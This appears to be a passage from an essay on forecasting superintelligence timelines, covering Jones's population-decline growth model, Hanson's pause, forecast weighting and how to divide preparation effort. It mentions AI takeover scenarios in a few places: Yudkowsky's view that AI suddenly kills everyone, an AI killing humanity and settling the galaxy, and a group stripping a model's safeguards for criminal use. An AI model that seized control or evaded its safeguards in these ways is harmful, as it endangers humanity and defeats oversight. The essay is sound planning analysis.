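The ceiling exists because a population that shrinks forever will only ever do a finite amount of work. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, all future generations together will do as much work as the starting population would in 100 years. If it shrinks by 0.5 percent, they will do as much as it would in 200 years. A small population that stays the same size has no such limit, so in the model its living standards keep rising forever, though ever more slowly.

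Jones also considers the objection that a smaller population would have more machines per person. This could sustain growth only if the population shrank faster than machines wore out. But each year the population might fall by 1 percent or less, while machines and buildings lose 3 to 5 percent or more of their value.

Waiting too long to act can make the decline permanent. In the version of Jones's model where parents choose how many children to have, they ignore the benefit that their children's ideas bring to everyone else, so a government could improve matters by subsidising children. If it does so early enough, population and income can both grow forever. But once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, extra people add so little to the existing stock of knowledge that even the best policy ends in stagnation. The threshold depends on the numbers Jones chose for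 the model.

The model's key assumption is that new ideas come only from people. Jones says his results are not a forecast and names AI as one thing that could overturn them. The model could also be too optimistic, because it assumes people never lose knowledge. If they did, living standards would eventually fall. The economist Michael Kremer noted that the technology of isolated Tasmania declined over thousands of years, though he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

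The same arithmetic affects the chance of superintelligence. Suppose the yearly chance is proportional to population, and population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year forever. If the yearly chance starts at 1.7 percent, superintelligence still has a 97 percent chance of arriving eventually. If it starts at 0.3 percent, as in the hard case above, the chance of eventual arrival is only about 45 percent. A shrinking population is therefore a serious obstacle only if superintelligence is very hard to build.

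### Hanson's long pause

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson's default forecast is an economic decline lasting several centuries, which is harsher than a slow approach to a ceiling. He expects the accompanying pause in innovation to begin in about 40 years. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* gives a later range, 50 to 100 years, in its summary of his view.

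He expects population to recover through insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. Rejecting new technology normally puts a group at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage would be small if nobody else was inventing much. These groups would pass on their own values and discard many of today's, much as Christians with large families came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

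The arithmetic of population growth makes this less strange than it sounds. If an insular group of 1 million doubled every 20 years while the other 10 billion people declined by 0.5 percent a year, the group would outnumber everyone else after about 230 years. Jones cites research that found fertility above seven children per woman among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, so such growth is possible for a few decades at least. But the group would have to keep its children from leaving for about ten generations. If departures or smaller families stretched the doubling time to 35 years, outnumbering everyone else would take about 370 years. Jabberwocking's *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is right, Hanson's forecast depends on whether many generations of daughters accept those conditions.

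The early date for the pause is the weakest part of the economic argument. In Nothing Human's interview *Robin Hanson on cultural evolution*, Hanson says he took the claim that innovation grinds to a halt from standard growth models. Jones's equations do not produce a halt within 40 years. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth that starts at 1 percent falls to 0.34 percent after 40 years if population shrinks 1 percent a year. It would fall to 0.45 percent even with constant population, because ideas get harder to find. World population also has not started to shrink. A complete halt would require another cause, such as markets becoming too small to cover the cost of research.

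Hanson's forecast also requires advanced AI to arrive late. He calls human-level AI before the pause an "off chance". In both 2012 and 2019, he thought it was at least a century away. Later, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150, said he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He made that estimate before more recent developments in AI.

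Hanson's caution comes partly from experience. In 1983 he left his graduate studies in physics to work on AI because new demonstrations had convinced him that it was close. After nine years in the field, he concluded that every decade since 1950 had produced equally impressive demonstrations. He now watches AI's share of what the world pays for work instead. That share is still tiny, as he would predict: the $100 billion in annualised revenue that Todd reports for OpenAI and Anthropic is roughly a tenth of one percent of world output. But a share of that size would pass one half in nine years if it doubled every year, so its current size is little guide to the next thirty. It is therefore only weak evidence for a date of 2150, and the AI results of 2026 are much stronger evidence against one.

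### Could births recover, or AI fill the gap?

Fertility may not stay low for centuries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound, because some women who have put off having children will still have them, but not much more without a large change in society. Other economists have suggested births could recover in rich countries as women's status improves. If medicine greatly lowered death rates, population could grow even with small families. Nobody has yet shown how a modern country can return to replacement fertility and stay there, but much could change over the nine or so generations between now and 2300. The rise of high-fertility groups that Hanson predicts would itself end the decline.

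A smaller population could also make better use of its talent. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* points to the researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. Doubling the share of people who do research would make up for about 140 years of population decline at 0.5 percent a year. The share can double only a few times, since it cannot exceed 100 percent.

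AI is a more powerful substitute, even if it is not superintelligent. If population falls by 0.5 percent a year, Jones's equations imply that AI would have to raise each person's research output by 3.2 to 3.5 percent a year to keep income growing at 1 percent, doubling that output about every twenty years. The twofold gain at the upper end of the median range in METR's May survey would by itself meet this requirement for about two decades if researchers everywhere achieved it.

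An AI tool that stopped improving would raise the ceiling on income but not remove it. If AI multiplied the flow of new ideas by ten and then never got better, a population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year would reach a maximum of 4 to 7 times its starting income, instead of about 2 to 2.5 times. But if AI can do the whole job of an ordinary researcher, companies can add researchers by building more chips. Research effort can then grow even as the population falls, so Jones's ceiling disappears. Hanson accepts that human-level AI would free the economy from the slow growth of the human population, but he disagrees about whether AI or population decline will come first.

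AI is already doing part of the work of researchers, and even on the early estimate, population will not peak until 2056. For Hanson to be right, AI would therefore have to stall soon and stay stalled for most of a century, or governments would have to ban it for that long. Either is possible, but together they make up only a small part of the two-in-three chance of no decisive superintelligence by 2050.

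### Capable AI with nobody permanently in charge

In a more likely version of the slow future, AI does a great deal of the world's work, but no person, government or machine gains lasting control. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes one in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications. In that scenario, progress levels off by late 2026. This did not happen, but the scenario's two endings could also follow a later plateau.

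In the calmer ending, investors lose interest, and AI becomes an ordinary tool. Cheap models run on phones and laptops, doctors learn to check an AI's recommendations, and people have time to adapt. In the other ending, a widely available model becomes just capable enough to be dangerous. A group removes its safeguards, criminals use it to attack companies and local governments, and the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models. Neither ending involves superintelligence, so a technical plateau would not guarantee a safe or stable world.

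Who owns the AI would still matter a great deal. CFG warns that power could concentrate among companies that build models, supply chips or own data centres. But without a decisive transition, rivals, successors or rebels could still undo what those companies, or a dictator with AI police, had done. Democratic institutions could be undone just as easily, so voters might have to defend them repeatedly.

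Changes in population would also shift power between countries. The United Nations projects that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow* (2024). If AI does most of the work, economic and military power will depend less on the size of a country's workforce and more on its chips and energy. Population size would still matter in elections and in the spread of languages and religions. Parents would continue to pass on only some of their values, so the culture of 2200 could differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of 1850.

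Other dangers would have longer to do harm. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and everything else together had a 0.1 percent chance each year of destroying civilisation, it would probably be gone by 3000. Geruso and Spears (2023) add that a small population might die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. This is hardly a concern at 4 billion people, since the world had about that many in the 1970s, and would become one only if the decline continued for many centuries.

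## How should a long-range forecast combine the two cases?

Forecasters usually predict a quantity that depends on an uncertain event by making one forecast in which the event happens and another in which it does not, then weighting the two by their probabilities. Here the "yes case" is decisive superintelligence by the end of 2050, and the "no case" is everything else. If p is the probability of the yes case, the mean forecast of a quantity X is

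E(X) = p × E(X | yes) + (1 − p) × E(X | no)

Suppose world output is 1 in 2050 in both cases. Over the next fifty years it grows by 10 percent a year in the yes case, reaching about 117, and by 1.5 percent a year in the no case, reaching about 2.1. If the yes case has a one-in-three chance, mean output in 2100 is about 40, which is far from the output in either case. The median is about 2.1, because the no case has more than half the probability. If the probability of the yes case rises above one half, the median becomes about 117.

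The jump is abrupt because each case has a single growth rate. In the last column of the table, growth is instead equally likely to be any rate from 5 to 15 percent in the yes case and any rate from 0 to 3 percent in the no case.

| Chance of the yes case | Mean output in 2100 | Median, single growth rates | Median, ranges of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 33% | 40 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
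| 45% | 54 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 55% | 65 | 117 | 18 |
| 67% | 79 | 117 | 37 |

The median still rises steeply when the probability of the yes case is near one half, so two forecasters who put that probability at 45 and 55 percent can publish very different medians even though they hardly disagree.

The result also depends on whether the forecaster averages growth rates or output. At a probability of one in three, the mean growth rate is 4.3 percent, which multiplies output by 8 over fifty years, while averaging output across the two cases gives a multiple of 40.

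The 10 percent is invented, and published growth rates vary much more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares five scenarios. One, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, has AI adding 0.12 percentage points to a historical trend of about 2.07 percent a year. Another draws on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of this decade. If 30 percent somehow lasted for fifty years, output would grow about 500,000-fold. Using that rate for the yes case would raise the mean from 40 to about 166,000 and leave the median at 2.1. The mean therefore depends almost entirely on a guess about growth in the less likely case.

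The yes case also includes futures with no human economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the same paper quotes, mainly expects growth to stay at 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If a fifth of the yes case ends this way, mean human output in 2100 falls from 40 to about 33. Readers can't see this possibility from the mean alone, so it is better to publish p and the forecast for each case as well.

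### Typologies of the far future

The same weighting works for different kinds of future. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes four families of long-range scenario. Humanity could go extinct. Civilisation could repeatedly collapse and recover. Technology could level off permanently, not far above its present level. Or humanity could enter a "posthuman" condition, in which technology or wealth has radically changed human life, for example by greatly extending it.

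Bostrom argued that repeated collapse and a plateau both become less likely over longer periods. If each cycle of collapse and recovery has a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction or posthumanity, the pattern has only a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty cycles. A plateau would require all countries to stop developing technology and never start again, and he thought a halt at today's level would break sharply with past trends. He calculated that the world would become about seven times richer between 2050 and 2100 if growth continued at the pace of the half-century before he wrote. In the "no" case above, it becomes only 2.1 times richer, a cautious figure that allows for a shrinking population.

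Decisive superintelligence by 2050 would make both extinction and posthumanity more likely to come early. It would make repeated collapse much less likely, since a superintelligence that survived its own arrival should be good at foreseeing disasters. A plateau would also become less likely, but a superintelligence is one of the few things that could enforce one. Bostrom thinks a very stable political system with powerful surveillance might choose to preserve the status quo.

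This table applies the weighting to the year 2200, with invented probabilities for each case:

| State of the world in 2200 | Yes case | No case | Combined, yes case at 33% | Combined, yes case at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 4% | 9% | 15% |
| Repeated collapse | 1% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Plateau, or still near today's condition | 9% | 38% | 28% | 19% |
| Posthumanity | 70% | 50% | 57% | 63% |

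Doubling the chance of the yes case raises the probability of extinction by more than half. It raises the probability of posthumanity by only about a tenth, because in the no case humanity still has 150 years after 2050 to become posthuman, with or without superintelligence.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) use four overlapping classes of trajectory in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*: the status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, and expansion into space. If decisive superintelligence does not arrive by 2050, the status quo could easily last for decades, though they doubt that it can last into the distant future. If decisive superintelligence does arrive by then, the status quo probably ends soon and expansion into space probably starts earlier.

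Their work on catastrophe matters most for the no case. They think the survivors of a global disaster would probably keep or redevelop agriculture, but that industry, once lost, would have about an even chance of returning. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, in Britain, and people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. A catastrophe before superintelligence is developed could therefore prevent it permanently instead of just delaying it.

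Neither typology classifies futures by who controls them. Baum and colleagues count any civilisation that descends from today's humans as human, even one led by machines that people built. If an AI killed everyone and then settled the galaxy, they would count the result as a great expansion of human civilisation. That outcome might also fall outside Bostrom's extinction family, which covers dying out without any meaningful replacement. A forecaster who uses either typology should add a separate probability for who or what directs the future.

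### How much to prepare for each case

A probability of one in three is too high to ignore. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, compares a minister who plans only for late AI to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The volcano will probably not erupt, but it would be irresponsible for the mayor to plan only for that outcome. Ord also argues against waiting until it is clear when AI will arrive, because by then only crude emergency measures would be left.

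How to divide the effort depends on both the probability of each case and how much good the effort does there, often called leverage. If the yes case has a one-in-three chance, an hour's work on it is worth more than an hour's work on the no case only if it would do more than twice as much good when that case occurs. Returns normally diminish as more people do the same work, so society should divide its effort between the cases. Under one simple assumption (each doubling of effort on a case adds the same benefit), the best shares are proportional to probability times leverage. The table gives the share for the yes case:

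| Chance of the yes case | Equal leverage | Three times the leverage in the yes case | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 33% | 33% | 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

Someone who thinks effort has ten times as much leverage in the yes case should put most of their effort there, even if that case has a probability of 10 percent. This is why some people plan for an outcome they think is unlikely.

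Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists reasons for and against focusing on early arrival. If superintelligence arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work matters more. Forecasters can also more easily predict which companies and governments will matter, and people who prepare for an early date can change plans if it passes. But founding a research field or negotiating a treaty takes years, and young people will have more influence later in their careers. Someone who thinks humanity would almost certainly fail in an early transition might also do more good by preparing for a later one. Delaney finds the case for early dates slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. For a forecaster with a 33 percent chance by 2050 and a median of 2070, the 30th percentile falls in the late 2040s.

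*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends several steps that would be useful even if superintelligence never came: spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, choosing responsible leaders, and building AI tools that improve collective decisions. It also proposes settling property rights in space early, which is much more urgent in the yes case.

An action that helps in both cases is not always the best choice. Suppose a project designed for one case does 100 units of good in that case and 10 in the other, while a general project does 60 in either. If the yes case has a one in three probability, the expected value is 60 for the general project, 40 for the project designed for the yes case, and 70 for the one designed for the no case. The general project is best only when the probability of the yes case is between about 44 and 56 percent. A planner who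 wanted to avoid a bad mistake would choose it even outside that range. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists among the common errors choosing the plan that minimises regret rather than the one that does the most good.

Long projects also lose less of their value than people often assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, which would leave the book with 80 percent of its expected value. A commenter on Forethought's essay replied that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This is a fair reason to start with the early case, though it does not help with projects that need ten years of uninterrupted work.

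### Objections to planning for the less likely case

If everyone follows this reasoning, the more likely case gets too little attention. If work on a case with a one-in-three chance has three times the leverage, that case would get 60 percent of all effort. If people who make this calculation ignore what others are doing, even more effort will go there, and their work will lose the extra value it had because the case was neglected. Each person therefore has to compare the current split of total effort with the best split and add to whichever case has too little. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging against early AI to betting on it.

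The estimates of leverage are also very uncertain. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They calculate the value of preventing an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of the future without a takeover. On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, Taylor puts the value of that future at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill puts it at 0.044 and 0.068. Both expect a slower transition to reduce the danger that a few people seize power. Leaving aside how likely each date is, focusing on 2027 therefore makes sense only if it would reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29 percent more than focusing on 2035 would on Taylor's figures, or 54 percent more on MacAskill's.

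MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that condition. They advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because it takes time to spend large sums well. They tentatively advise people who want to improve futures in which no takeover happens to plan for about 2045. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured the short timeline. Leverage estimates this unstable can justify moving some effort towards the less likely case, but they hardly justify moving almost all of it.

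Another objection concerns tiny probabilities of affecting enormous numbers of lives. Suppose a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a future with 10¹⁵ lives. Its expected benefit is 1,000 lives, more than that of a donation certain to save ten. But nobody can tell one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, and at one in a quadrillion the expected benefit is a single life. Yudkowsky named the extreme version "Pascal's mugging". In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill so many people that even a minute chance of the threat being real seems to justify paying.

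One in three is not a tiny probability, so the objection does not apply to preparing for the yes case in general. It applies more to the chance that one person's work changes the outcome. A reasonable test is whether everyone working on the problem could together change the odds meaningfully, such as by a percentage point. If so, one person's tiny contribution can still be worthwhile, as a vote in an election can. If even the combined effort would have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the size of the stakes is a poor reason to choose it over work with measurable benefits.

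### Does a yes-or-no question divide the future well?

The end of 2050 is an arbitrary cutoff. A superintelligence that becomes decisive on 1 January 2051 belongs to the no case, although its effects would be almost the same as if it had arrived a day earlier. This problem undermines the calculation of world output, which assumed 1.5 percent growth in the no case until 2100. If the constant yearly rate behind the one-in-three figure continues after 2050, the no case has a 57 percent chance of decisive superintelligence by 2100.

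If growth rises from 1.5 to 10 percent whenever decisive superintelligence arrives, the median arrival date is about 2067, and median output in 2100 is about 30 instead of 2.1. The mean rises only from 40 to 53. If the forecaster uses the earlier example, in which superintelligence may be either fairly easy or very hard to build, the median arrival date moves to about 2077 and median output falls to about 13. A forecast for 2100 therefore depends at least as much on when superintelligence arrives after 2050 as on whether it arrives by then.

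Superintelligence may also arrive too gradually to date. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, with superintelligence above it. From the valley, hikers can usefully talk about being inside the cloud or above it, and pack ropes for the fog. But as they climb, the mist thickens so slowly that they cannot agree when they entered it. The comparison supports using the concept of superintelligence in long-range plans, but it also means that people in 2050 might disagree about which case they were in.

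Some quantities vary more within each case than between the two. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and others to forecast the American economy, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 under rapid progress and 2.5 percent overall, which implies about 2.3 percent in the other scenarios.

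Within the rapid scenario, however, the economists' 80 percent range for growth ran from 1 to 7 percent. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that knowing whether AI progress was rapid would remove less than a fifth of the variance (a standard measure of spread) in the growth forecast. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, not because they disagree about how fast it will develop. Decisive superintelligence might affect growth much more than rapid progress by 2030 would. In the example with growth ranges of 5 to 15 percent and 0 to 3 percent, knowing whether superintelligence occurs would remove 83 percent of the variance. The value of splitting the forecast therefore depends on the assumed effects of superintelligence as well as on the quantity being forecast.

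Forecasters can test how useful a dividing question is. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people and wrote 75 questions about events that might change their estimates of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 if each event happened and if it did not. A question scored well if its answer was likely to change the estimate a lot. A question about whether AI would deprive many people of things such as voting, freedom of movement or access to their money scored 3.55 percent of the maximum. A popular question about machines reaching human-level intelligence scored 0.14 percent. This supports dividing the future by who has control rather than by what AI can do. However, the eight forecasters were relatively sceptical of AI risk, and the experts were more interested in capabilities.

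### More dates or more levels

Several dates are more useful than one cutoff when the timing affects what people should do. Ord uses American presidential terms to divide Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts: 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. Each period would involve different leaders and perhaps different leading companies. MacAskill and Taylor's three dates also call for different plans, though all three could belong to the yes case.

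Using several levels of decisiveness instead of a yes-or-no split helps when AI could change the world without settling who directs it. The earlier three-step example gave decisive superintelligence 34 percent, superintelligence that is not decisive 18 percent, AI that stays near human level 28 percent, and no AGI 20 percent. If output after 2050 grows by 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.5 percent a year in these four cases, mean output in 2100 is 43 times the 2050 level, close to the 40 times in the yes-or-no version. The median is 11.5 times instead of 2.1, because the no case now includes worlds with powerful AI and fast growth.

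More categories also require more guesses. Three dates and four levels make twelve combinations, each needing a probability and a forecast of output, population or politics. Few forecasters have enough evidence for all twelve, and many of the numbers would look more precise than they are. A single yes-or-no question works well for predicting who governs in 2200, since decisiveness is defined by control. Forecasts of economic output would benefit from at least two more categories, one for superintelligence that arrives late and one for superintelligence that people still control.

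Planners can also use scenarios without probabilities. CFG's five scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems, and each has two endings. A government cannot calculate a mean or median from these, but it can check whether a policy would fail badly in any of the ten endings. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of test over choosing the most convincing expert. They also warn that governments need to prepare for several scenarios because, if AI advances very quickly, there may be too little time to adjust policies as evidence comes in.
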